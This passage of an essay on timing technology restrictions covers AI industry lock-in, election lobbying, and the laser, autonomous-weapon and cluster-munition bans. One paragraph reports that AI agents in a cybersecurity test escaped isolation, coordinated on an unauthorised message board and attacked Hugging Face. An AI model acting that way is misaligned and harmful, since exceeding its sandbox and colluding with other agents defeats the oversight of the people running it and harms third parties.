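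The $3 trillion, about a tenth of what the American economy produces in a year, greatly overstates what a restriction on AI would cost society. The companies also use their data centres for ordinary cloud storage, shopping and advertising. If Meta has to pay rent on a building it can no longer use for AI, the rent is a transfer to the landlord, and society loses only the difference in value between that use and the next best one. If construction hasn't started, a ban costs society little, even if the tenant has signed the lease.

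The figures are better evidence of political lock-in. A company with 30 years of rent to pay has a strong reason to oppose any law that would leave the building idle. More people will share that interest if AI developers sell shares to the public, because a fall in a developer's value would then also hurt pension funds and small savers. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing in November 2026, according to The Next Web.

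Competition among companies is enough to explain the building, and none of this shows that they are building in order to block regulation. Investors are uneasy about the spending, and Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it as a cause of a $1 trillion fall in the stock market in October. Even if investors are right that companies have overbuilt, the lock-in will remain. A data centre that cost 100 and yields only 80 should not have been built, but once it exists, a ban on using it would still deprive society of up to 80 in value.

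### How a policy creates its own defenders

The common explanation that bad policies survive because their beneficiaries lobby for them is incomplete, as Coate and Morris (1995) point out in *Policy Persistence*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1999. Farmers organised well enough to keep a subsidy should have been able to obtain it in the first place, so its earlier existence would not explain why it survives. For the earlier policy to make a difference, having it must make its beneficiaries willing to fight harder for it.

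They argue that sunk investment makes a policy more valuable to the firms that have adapted to it. In their example, a tariff leads manufacturers to switch from making exports to making goods that compete with imports. Once the manufacturers have retooled, the tariff is worth more to them than before.

The same steps apply if the policy is to leave an AI system unrestricted. Suppose a company earns 10 a year from an ordinary product. It could rebuild its business around the AI system and earn 15 a year if the law leaves the system unrestricted, or 4 if the law restricts it. Rebuilding costs 3, and so does switching back to the ordinary product. The company's unrestricted use of the system would cause other people 15 a year in harm.

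Start with the second year, when a politician has to decide whether to restrict the system.

1. If the company has not rebuilt, freedom to use the system is worth 2 to it: the 15 it could earn, minus 3 for rebuilding, minus the 10 it earns already.
2. If it has rebuilt, the same freedom is worth 8. It earns 15 without a restriction, but only 7 with one, because it must pay 3 to go back to a business that earns 10. The difference of 6 is twice the cost of switching.
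3. The politician cares about society's wealth but also likes campaign contributions, and will sacrifice 2 of society's wealth for 1 of contributions. If the company has not rebuilt, failing to restrict makes society 13 poorer, so the politician wants at least 6.5. The company will pay no more than 2, and the restriction passes.
4. If the company has rebuilt, failing to restrict makes society only 7 poorer, so the politician wants 3.5. The company is willing to pay up to 8, and the restriction fails.

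In the first year, the company decides whether to rebuild based on what it will earn over both years. If the law doesn't restrict the system that year, rebuilding will earn the company 23.5 after paying the contribution, compared with 20 for staying as it is, so it rebuilds. If the law does restrict the system that year, rebuilding will earn only 12.5, so it doesn't. The first year's law therefore determines the second year's, although the politician, the company and the harm are the same in both.

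This example contains both kinds of lock-in. The first is the data centre effect, in which society's gain from restricting the system falls from 13 to 7 because the company has already rebuilt. The second is a fall in *q*, because the restriction fails even though it would still make society better off by 7. Neither kind would occur if switching cost nothing, and Coate and Morris expect policies to last longer where people have sunk more money.

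The model also poses a problem for people who want to learn about AI by trying it out. Suppose the first year of unrestricted use would bring the public a one-time benefit of 20, perhaps in knowledge. A one-year trial would be worthwhile, because the benefit exceeds the 15 of harm. But the trial will continue for a second year, doing another 15 of harm and leaving the public 10 worse off. Voters who understand this should refuse the trial, even though it would be good for them if it could end on time. Coate and Morris call this political failure.

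Restrictions create defenders in the same way, because companies that have paid to comply have less to gain from repeal. The theory therefore supports the premise that early rules are hard to undo as much as it undermines the premise that rules can still be adopted later. It predicts that whichever policy comes first will tend to last, which is a reason to risk the mistake that would do less harm if it became permanent.

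Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI. The first is that only the company can lobby, because each citizen loses too little to organise. Coate and Morris say that their result depends critically on this, and that organised citizens would prevent policies that make society poorer. The second is that the politician's character is fixed, so voters can't respond to the first year's policy by electing somebody less interested in contributions. The American elections of November 2026 give some reason to doubt both assumptions.

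### What the AI industry's election money bought

Companies that begin to lobby seldom stop. Between 1999 and 2006, a listed American firm that had lobbied in the previous year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying again, according to a London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2015). Firms that had lobbied before accounted for 96 percent of lobbying spending in a typical year. If AI follows this pattern, today's AI lobby will still be active when better evidence arrives.

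The AI industry's wealth doesn't guarantee that its lobbying will succeed. *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* points out that the industries governments in the United States and Europe protect most, such as textiles, steel and shipbuilding, have been declining for decades. The paper connects this with a tendency for interest groups to fight harder to avoid losses than to make gains. AI is growing quickly, so on that pattern its lobbying should be less successful than its wealth suggests. But a ban on something companies already sell would be a loss, and they might fight it much harder than a ban on something they only hoped to sell.

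AI and cryptocurrency interests both funded super PACs for the 2026 elections. These are political committees that can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), the two industries' super PACs spent $250 million in total, with $170 million from the crypto side, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI.

The money did badly in competitive races, where it could have made a difference. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side these committees supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the vote. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans whom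 AI super PACs supported also lost, including in the South Carolina race that was the groups' largest bet of the general election. Public First, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

Public First has an obvious interest in that interpretation, and other causes may explain much of the result. Democrats won control of Congress, so a committee that had spent most of its money on Republicans in close races would have lost many of those races whatever voters thought of AI. Some of the worst losses were also the crypto industry's. The most expensive was the Ohio Senate race, where it spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out and he won.

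Such committees also do more than try to win close races. White describes how crypto groups spread small sums across safe seats to reward loyal candidates. Fairshake, the largest of these groups, backed 74 favourites, all of whom won and are now in Congress or soon will be. White argues that the committees' influence depends heavily on politicians' fear of them, and that the losses have reduced this fear. That inference is reasonable, but the next vote on a bill the industry dislikes will be a better test.

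The industry could also spend far more on politics. The $80 million is about one dollar for every $10,000 that the five largest investors may put into infrastructure in 2026. If a serious restriction threatened even 1 percent of that investment, spending ten or twenty times as much to oppose it could still be worth it.

But there is clear evidence of opposition that Coate and Morris's model leaves out. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI committees changed their tactics before the vote because of a backlash in both parties. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping to decide important races. A data centre's neighbours are far easier to organise than the scattered victims of biased software because they live near one another. Their complaint may not be about dangerous AI, and a politician who opposes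 a local data centre may have no view on what models should be allowed to do. Still, stopping construction is the kind of restriction that the example above favours, because it comes before the money is spent.

Not all companies oppose restrictions. AI developers may prefer one known federal rule to many uncertain ones, as Meta has with children's apps. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business because it insisted on limits to how the military could use its model. A company that already observes a limit may gain from a law that imposes it on competitors. This makes some restrictions more likely, though probably not those that would hurt every large developer at once.

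### Incidents that raise the demand for rules

Harm can make lawmakers more willing to act even as use and investment make acting harder. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

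On 16 November, California sued the company, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate precautions (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). If California wins, developers will have a strong reason to take more care, even without a new statute. That would support Rinehart's argument that existing law can do much of what new restrictions would do. It would also support Gans, whose model of competing technologies often favours liability for harm over bans in advance, because a developer who expects to pay for damage will take even uncertain damage into account. Neither argument helps if the damage is more than the developer can pay for.

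The break-in is close to the ideal case for advocates of waiting, because it was alarming and public, came before any catastrophe, and gave lawmakers specific facts to legislate about. If legislatures respond well to incidents like this, *q* may be higher after a few years of waiting than at the start.

Five months after the break-in, there were serious bills in Congress and a state lawsuit, but no binding federal limit on the systems involved. Five months is short for legislation, so it is too early to conclude that the warning has failed. The greater worry is that attention will fade before the bills pass. Downloadable models will keep improving in the meantime.

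Public alarm may also produce a poor restriction. Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately and may do something heavy-handed. On this view, a government could be likely to impose some restriction after a disaster but unlikely to impose a good one. The worked model's *q* should be the probability of a good one, because it refers to a restriction that delivers its expected benefits.

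### Whether q has risen or fallen since 2023

Whether *q* has fallen depends on the restriction. It has clearly fallen for a ban on having or using already published models. In 2023, a government that wanted to limit what ordinary people could run on their own hardware faced much weaker models. Now it would be trying to recall models with abilities that were state of the art only months ago, some of them from publishers in another country.

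*q* has probably risen for limits on what companies may sell, or on the training of more capable models. Both activities depend on a small number of large companies and on data centres that nobody can hide or copy. The main obstacle in 2023 was a lack of political interest. Since then, California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI, a state has sued a leading developer, and candidates have found that they can oppose the industry and still win elections. But the industry's lobby has also grown, and federal preemption could still take away the states' power, so the rise is uncertain.

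Because *q* is the chance of keeping the power to restrict multiplied by the chance of using it, *q* can rise even as the power becomes harder to keep. Suppose that in 2023 a government had a 95 percent chance of keeping the power to limit the most advanced systems and a 30 percent chance of using it if necessary, which puts *q* at about 0.29. If those chances are now 80 and 55 percent, *q* is 0.44. These figures are guesses, but only very optimistic ones would raise *q* to the 0.85 at which waiting broke even in Pindyck's original case.

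Restrictions that would idle existing data centres or take away systems people have built their work around would do more harm now than in 2023. The harm from limiting the next round of construction or training has grown much less. Political interest can also return after it fades, but publishing model weights and spending money are irreversible. A government deciding which restrictions can safely wait should therefore be most wary of delaying those that only work before weights are published or data centres are built.

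## Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons: acting before a weapon is widely used

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet issued such weapons in large numbers, and the treaty is the best-known modern example of a pre-emptive ban, meaning one adopted before anyone has used the weapon. Campaigners also want a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the same UN convention as the laser ban, and any agreement still requires consensus. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting a text, without deciding whether it would be binding.

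### From science fiction to a treaty

Armies have used lasers since the mid-1960s to measure the distance to a target. The same kind of beam can destroy a retina, and by the mid-1970s the United States was paying companies to develop lasers as weapons. Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, but made no progress for two decades. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes another attempt by Sweden and Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986. A few states with an interest in the weapons opposed it. Most of the others didn't know about the research and "thought that such weapons were science-fiction".

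The ICRC, where Doswald-Beck was a lawyer, responded by holding four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991 to collect evidence. The experts first considered whether anyone was likely to make the weapons on a large scale and whether the weapons would really blind people. In 1990, specialists studied the effects of lasers on the eye and then compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban argued that it is better to be blinded than killed. The last meeting brought together 37 officials from 22 countries and several of the scientists. They disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding with lasers, but the great majority wanted a specific rule.

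Peters (1996) reports some of the evidence against the idea that blinding is merciful in *Blinding Laser Weapons*. Conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of their casualties, and about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within 50 days, while blinded soldiers never do. Experts also thought it nearly impossible to build a laser weapon that would only dazzle, because a beam that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one. All of this evidence came from laboratories, hospitals and earlier wars. In Gans's terms, laboratory work could reveal this kind of harm, so waiting for armies to use the weapons would have led to more injuries without teaching us much more.

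The evidence did not persuade many governments that the matter was urgent. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. The conference was meant to tighten the rules on landmines, and Sweden had to press hard for permission to discuss anything else. By January 1995, 25 states supported a protocol on lasers. The United States was the only state to oppose any such protocol.

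That spring the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair, and its sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major use. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser, the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS). Doswald-Beck writes that this news ended "a certain indifference" in ministries that had expected such weapons only in the distant future, if at all. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry in support of a ban, and on 1 September Perry reversed American policy. The conference opened on 25 September and adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, known as Protocol IV, on 13 October.

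States banned blinding lasers before they were widely used, though they may already have been used in war. A Red Cross statement in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) calls it the first ban on a weapon before its deployment since states outlawed exploding bullets in 1868. But Doswald-Beck notes that the British navy had put a laser called the Dazzle Sight on its ships in the early 1980s and later withdrawn it. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) also quotes an American military intelligence report that laser eye injuries had very probably occurred in the Iran-Iraq War.

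### What the ban covers, and what militaries gave up

Protocol IV prohibits states from using laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. It protects the naked eye and eyes behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses. States may not transfer such weapons to anyone, and they must take all feasible precautions, including training, to avoid blinding people with other lasers.

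The protocol still allows armies to use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind a person by accident. It also allows dazzlers, which blind temporarily, and lasers that destroy sensors. It doesn't forbid research, production or possession. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that a ban would require inspections, which there was no time to negotiate.

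The protocol's text also has a gap. It exempts accidental blinding by lasers used "against optical equipment", but a laser fired at a soldier's binoculars blinds the soldier without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding would be deliberate and therefore illegal. Peters, who attended the talks for Human Rights Watch, considers the exemption significant. Soon after the conference, a US Army legal memorandum went further and suggested that states had banned only the mass blinding of soldiers. Perry rejected that reading in May 1996.

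American programmes give the best measure of what militaries gave up. By one estimate that Peters cites, the United States had spent more than $400 million on research and testing by 1995. It had prototypes of at least five weapons, two of which, Stingray and Dazer, were sent to the Gulf War but not used. On 31 August 1995, the day before Perry changed the policy, the Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for 50 LCMS units and 25 training versions. It planned to buy about 2,500 units in a $275 million programme. The Pentagon cancelled that programme on 5 October, while diplomats in Vienna were settling the final wording of the protocol.

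The $400 million could not be recovered whatever the conference decided, so it was not a cost of the ban. The contract covered about 6 percent of the planned LCMS programme, so the Pentagon stopped before spending most of the money. The ban did give up the weapons' future military usefulness, but that seems to have been small. The beams needed a clear line of sight, smoke weakened them, and an operator often could not tell whether a shot had hit. Perry found little support among senior officers for blinding as a tactic, and a deputy under secretary said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Much of this evidence comes from campaigners, and an army that planned to buy 2,500 lasers must have seen some use for them. But the Pentagon probably would not have been willing to cancel within five weeks if it had thought them important.

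A ban can also rule out something that later proves useful. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out that the law forbids a laser that blinds but allows one that burns its target to death. An earlier Just Security post adds that treatments for blindness are improving, so the medical assumptions behind the ban may become obsolete. If armies would have used blinding lasers in place of lethal weapons, the ban may lead to more deaths. But this assumes that soldiers would have spared the people they blinded. Peters thinks they would more likely have blinded enemies and then attacked them with ordinary weapons.

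### Is a ban likeliest when a weapon is almost ready?

Based on the laser case, the ICRC blog post advises regulating autonomous weapons when they seem imminent. It calls the period between that point and a weapon's first use in battle a "viability window", when campaigners can create urgency by warning that the weapon could spread rapidly. Once the weapon has been used, armies may come to depend on it. The post considers this window the best opportunity for a ban, though it doesn't guarantee one.

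If this is right, it supports waiting, but only until a particular moment. It also implies that *q*, the chance of acting later, rises and then falls.

The order of events only partly supports the idea that blinding lasers were banned because their use was imminent. In August 1994, 12 of the 13 states that spoke on the subject already approved of a ban on blinding with lasers, and 25 supported a protocol by January 1995, before the Norinco laser went on show. The main change between January and September was in the position of the United States, whose consent the conference needed. Imminence may well have helped change that position. The approaching LCMS purchase gave Human Rights Watch and Congress something definite to oppose, and the Chinese sale gave American commanders a reason to fear for their own troops. A US Marine Corps paper had warned that enemy lasers could make it unsafe for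 marines to look through binoculars. In explaining the LCMS cancellation, the Pentagon cited a chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading.

An older ban, by contrast, ended because the weapon had become viable. In 1899, states at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. They chose a temporary ban because balloons were inaccurate and they expected something better soon. By the next conference, in 1907, airships and aeroplanes had made bombing from the air a real prospect. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed an extension, and the general prohibition lapsed. The first successful bombing from an aeroplane came in 1911. The five-year limit was an early sunset clause, and when states had to reconsider the ban, several decided that they wanted the weapon.

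As a weapon gets closer to use, what states learn about it can therefore help a ban or destroy it. By 1995 the Pentagon had learned that blinding lasers were of little use to it and that its enemies might soon have them, whereas several governments had learned by 1907 that aircraft might win wars.

Cruelty is another possible explanation for the laser ban, and it certainly helped. The cover of the ICRC's 1994 brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. But landmines were also cruel and far better known, and they were the main subject of the same conference. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that delegates in Vienna finished the laser protocol but not the landmine rules. Armies had relied on mines for decades. Submarines are an even clearer case. The American delegation to the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 received about 400,000 letters and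 telegrams asking for restraints on submarines and about 4,000 against. States wrote rules to protect merchant ships, but the major navies ignored them in the Second World War because submarines were so effective.

The ban's narrowness also mattered, but it is closely tied to low military value, since the United States and Britain kept narrowing the text until it covered little that they wanted. They refused a general ban on blinding as a method of warfare because they feared that soldiers using rangefinders might face war crimes charges. Negotiators thus limited what militaries had to give up by choosing what to restrict. They could do this because they could describe a blinding laser in a sentence and separate it from the lasers that armies used every day.

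| Weapon | Situation at the time of the talks | Military value, as states saw it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Crude and inaccurate | Low | Five-year ban |
| Bombing from aircraft, 1907 | Nearly usable | Possibly high | General ban lapsed |
| Submarines, 1922–36 | In service | High | Rules that navies ignored |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Nearly on sale | Low | Lasting ban |
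| Landmines, 1995 | In wide use | Considerable | Talks deadlocked in Vienna |

Military value predicts the results in these five cases better than timing does, since aircraft in 1907 and lasers in 1995 were both nearly finished weapons but had opposite outcomes. Five cases can't prove a rule, though, and military value is easy to judge in hindsight.

### The dispute over the laser precedent

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to diplomats, asked states to ban fully autonomous weapons as they had banned blinding lasers. Both weapons offend many people's sense of humanity and could spread quickly to governments and armed groups that ignore the law. In both debates, opponents of a ban feared it would hold back useful technology. Human Rights Watch replied that laser-guided weapons and laser eye surgery had developed freely since the blinding laser ban was adopted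 in 1995. It also said that the prospect of proliferation had helped to persuade militaries to accept that ban. An ICRC report had predicted that only rich countries would have blinding lasers for 20 or 30 years at most, after which their own soldiers would be exposed to them.

In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof replied that lasers were a poor model. Crootof combines a historical study of successful weapons bans with a similar one by Sean Watts, another expert on the law of war, to list twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. She finds that only one, an active public campaign, favours a ban on autonomous weapons. The table compares the two weapons on some of these conditions.

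| Condition that favours a ban | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Other weapons can do the same job | Yes, dazzlers often can | No, where people could not survive or react in time |
| States understand the weapon's effects | Yes | No, nothing similar exists |
| Armies have not adopted it | Yes | No, some systems are in use |
| It causes needless suffering | Yes | Not necessarily |
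| The ban can be clear and narrow | Yes | No agreed definition |
| The public campaigns against it | Yes | Yes |

Violators would also be hard to catch. An inspector can't tell from the outside whether a drone's software or a distant operator chooses the target, and a software update could quickly change which one does.

There have been too few weapons bans for history to show which of the twelve conditions matter. Several of the conditions also largely overlap. For example, giving up a weapon will cause little disruption if other weapons can do the same job. But Crootof doesn't need all twelve, because high military value and the lack of a clear boundary would be enough to distinguish autonomous weapons from blinding lasers.

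Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this reply. It conceded that blinding lasers would not have been "a groundbreaking addition to warfare", and argued that the revolutionary nature of autonomous weapons makes a ban more pressing. Human Rights Watch and Crootof can both be right, because a ban could prevent more harm even if states are less likely to agree to one. The decision about timing depends on whether agreement would become more or less likely with time, and a low chance of success in 2015 does not settle that.

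Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also thought it unlikely that states would soon accept a specific treaty, largely because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. This is a military version of the option value argument for delay. Suppose a ban would be worth 20 to a government because it would spare the country's own soldiers and civilians harm. If the government knows that the weapon's military value is only 5, it should sign. Now suppose the weapon has a 25 percent chance of being worth 60 and is otherwise useless. Its average value is 15, so a government that had to make a permanent choice today would still sign. But a government that can wait will keep the weapon if it proves valuable and sign the ban if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore worth 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30 on average, compared with 20 for signing now.

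Waiting is still better for this government if it has more than a one in three chance of getting the ban later should the weapon prove useless. A government that hopes to own a decisive weapon can therefore still prefer to wait after *q* has fallen a long way. Its calculation leaves out the people in other countries whom the weapon would kill. By contrast, two decades of research had settled most of the doubt about blinding lasers, so the Pentagon had little to gain from keeping that option open.

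### The autonomous weapons talks, 2013 to 2026

In little over a year, a ban on autonomous weapons went from a campaign group's proposal to the subject of an international meeting attended by more than 80 states (Crootof, *The Killer Robots Are Here*, 2015). Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up the issue in 2013 and held informal meetings of experts from 2014. Human Rights Watch hoped that the parties would agree at their December 2016 review conference to negotiate a treaty, and would finish it within one or two years. Instead, the conference set up a group of governmental experts, which began work in 2017.

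In 2019 the group agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles. At the next review conference, in 2021, states could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they told the group to prepare elements of an "instrument" by the end of 2026, without saying whether it would be a treaty or something weaker.

States that opposed waiting argued that the technology was advancing faster than the law. At a meeting in August 2019, Brazil spoke of a "narrow historical window of opportunity", and Chile urged the others to act that day. These states also feared an arms race. More than 3,000 researchers in AI and robotics had warned in 2015 that autonomous weapons would be cheap, need no rare materials and reach the black market. Campaigners added that such weapons might be unable to tell civilians from fighters, or to judge whether an attack would harm civilians too much.

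Russia and the United States were among the states that preferred to wait. Russia argued in 2017 that it was too early to prohibit anything without working examples. The United States held that the existing law of war already applied to these weapons, and that autonomy might spare civilians by making attacks more precise. If so, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths, which is a serious reason for delay. But this claim is hard to test in a laboratory, unlike the effect of a laser on an eye. Whether a machine makes fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier depends on the battlefield, the enemy's attempts to deceive it and the orders it is given, so the evidence would come only after armies had used the weapons.

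Armies began to use something like autonomous weapons while the talks went on. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones the year before, and that these could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed a person by itself. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have fielded drones that can follow a target at the end of their flight after jamming cuts the operator's signal. Usually a person has picked the target first, so many governments would not call these drones fully autonomous. But jamming gives both armies a strong reason to automate more of the task.

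It is difficult to say when the viability window for autonomous weapons was open. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, while Crootof wrote in the same month that autonomous weapons were already in use, because they used different thresholds for autonomy. A blinding laser went on sale openly at an arms fair, whereas weapons have gained autonomy one function at a time, so there may never have been a moment when all governments saw autonomous weapons as imminent but not yet real.

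The convention had 128 parties when its Seventh Review Conference met in November 2026. They decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a binding treaty. The conference agreed that states would draft a text in 2027 and 2028, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. This is more than the parties had agreed to before, but even if they finish on time, 15 years will have passed since they took up autonomous weapons.

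#### Deferral, consensus or military value

The consensus rule helps explain this deadlock, because it lets a few powerful states block what most others support. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and only three voted against it. But the same rule was in force in 1995, when the laser protocol passed because the United States had stopped opposing it. So the rule explains how a major power's objection leads to deadlock, but not why the power objects.

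States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for cluster munitions. The United States and Russia would probably not join. The post on the ICRC blog argues that a ban without them would still do much to stigmatise the weapons, and Human Rights Watch suggests that stigma kept even states outside Protocol IV from using blinding lasers. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because those states' armies had little reason to want the lasers.

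Military value is the better explanation for the opposition itself. American and Russian diplomats were resisting a binding treaty well before the full-scale war in Ukraine, when militaries mostly still only hoped the weapons would be useful, and the war has given them more reason to resist. So deferral probably didn't lose a ban that was within reach in 2016, because the chance of persuading both powers was already low. Waiting has reduced that chance further, and armies that now rely on partly autonomous drones would lose more under a ban.

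Waiting has been less damaging to milder rules. Crootof expected that states might regulate what they would not prohibit, as they had with nuclear weapons, and recommended a general convention with later protocols on particular problems. Trabucco, who studies military law at the University of Copenhagen, similarly judges AI weapons "too diffuse to ban outright, too consequential to ignore", and warns that the alternative to acting now may be waiting for a catastrophe to create the political will. A rule that relies on no army having an autonomous weapon becomes much harder to adopt once soldiers depend on it, but a rule that limits where or for how long the weapon may operate can still protect civilians after armies have bought it.

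## Cluster munitions: acting after decades of use

States banned blinding lasers before armies depended on them, but they did not ban cluster munitions until 2008, after about sixty years of use. Common Dreams (2010) reports that at least 18 governments had used these weapons in 39 countries and areas.

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history of the ban, describes a French artillery shell that spread 63 submunitions over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres, roughly one and a half to two and a half football pitches. This wide spread is useful against scattered troops, but in a town it hits anyone in the area, including civilians.

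Some submunitions land without exploding. If 1 percent fail, shells that carry 63 each leave about two duds for every three shells fired. If 10 percent fail, each shell leaves about six. Like a landmine, a dud can explode years later when a farmer digs it up or a child picks it up.

American aircraft bombed Laos from 1964 to 1973, and people there are still dying from bomblets that failed to explode. Mines Action Canada (2026) quotes Phongsavath Manitong, who was blinded and lost an arm to one at 16 on the way home from school. Loren Persi, who leads the team behind the yearly *Cluster Munition Monitor*, told reporters that "it took decades" before surveys in Laos confirmed that casualties ran to many thousands (UN News, 2025). Somebody had to go from village to village and ask, so time alone did not produce that knowledge.

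### Left out of the talks in the 1970s

In 1980 states restricted napalm but not cluster munitions, although American forces had used both on a large scale in Vietnam. Rosert (2018), in *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, traces how this happened. In talks that began in 1974, seven states led by Sweden proposed banning both weapons. The proposal on cluster munitions met resistance, and at a session in Lugano in 1976 the group turned to weapons on which agreement looked more likely. By the time UN negotiations opened in 1978, only Mexico was still asking for a ban on cluster munitions. Those negotiations produced the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has a protocol on incendiary weapons but none on cluster munitions.

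Rosert's explanation is that hardly anyone was paying attention. Between 1945 and 1980, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* mentioned napalm about seven times as often as cluster munitions, and they mentioned protests and other public action against napalm 14 times as often as action against cluster munitions. Readers knew that napalm burned people, but the papers rarely explained what a cluster munition did to a body. Israel's use of American cluster munitions against civilian targets in Lebanon caused a scandal in 1978, but no further stories kept attention on the issue.

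This history counts against the argument for waiting. Governments in 1976 lacked good figures on duds, but they knew enough to put the weapon on a short list of especially inhumane ones. They could have acted and didn't, so the premise that failed was the last of the five. Napalm also complicates the previous section's pattern, in which military value predicted the outcome, because states restricted it even though armies valued it. But the restriction is weak, since it limits attacks near civilians and lets armies keep their stocks.

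HSFK's *Permissive Effects of International Norms* summarises a dissertation in which Rosert argues that the norms against napalm and landmines helped delay the norm against cluster munitions.

### Lebanon and the Oslo process

Defenders of cluster munitions reasonably answered complaints about duds by proposing to build submunitions that failed less often. In 2006 Israel used relatively modern ones in Lebanon, with a claimed failure rate of 1 to 2 percent. According to *Cluster munitions*, an online course text, a 2007 report on what they left behind put the rate close to 10 percent. After that it was hard to argue that engineers would solve the problem.

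Here, as in Gans's model, use revealed a harm that earlier testing had understated, though only because somebody counted the duds.

Norway led the campaign for a ban. It imposed a moratorium on its own cluster munitions even though they made up 40 percent of its arsenal and had a failure rate supposedly below 1 percent, according to *Banning Evil*. In November 2006 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, failed to agree on a new protocol. Campaigners left that forum after this one attempt, as World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out, and Norway invited willing states to Oslo. The rules of this new process allowed a two-thirds majority to decide if consensus failed.

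About 18 months later, on 30 May 2008, these states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It bans use, production, transfer and stockpiling, and requires members to clear duds and help survivors. The negotiators began with a ban on all cluster munitions and made governments justify each exception, which put the burden of proof on the weapon's defenders. By leaving the consensus forum, they removed the veto of the United States, Russia and China, none of which has joined the convention.

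### The price of lateness

The Cluster Munition Coalition, the campaign behind the treaty, published its latest *Monitor* in September 2026. The figures below come from Mines Action Canada's account of it and from Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026).

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Members of the convention | 112 |
| Stocks that members have destroyed | 1.49 million munitions, holding 179 million submunitions |
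| Declared stocks that members still have to destroy | None |
| Stocks outside the convention | Unknown, since non-members need not declare them |
| Contaminated countries and areas | 29, of which 11 are members |
| People killed or injured in 2025 | At least 1,063 |
| Countries that produce the weapon or reserve the right to | 18, none of them members |

Destroying the stocks prevented harm that would have been very hard to undo. If armies had fired all 179 million submunitions and 10 percent had failed, they would have left about 18 million duds. Members destroyed 64,898 remnants in 2025, and at that rate, clearing 18 million would take more than 270 years. Armies would never have fired most of these weapons, so the harm prevented was much smaller. But the ban did disarm some countries that had used them. Britain, which had used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, gave up its whole stock.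 Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since 2008.

Clearance is slow and expensive. Donors and governments spent about $116 million addressing contamination in member countries in 2025, or roughly $1,800 for each remnant destroyed, although the money also paid for other work, such as surveys. Since 2021 only one member, Bosnia and Herzegovina, has finished clearing its land. The work also depends on politics in donor countries. When the United States froze its aid in February 2025, clearance stalled in several regions, and later cuts closed the main long-term project for survivors in Laos.

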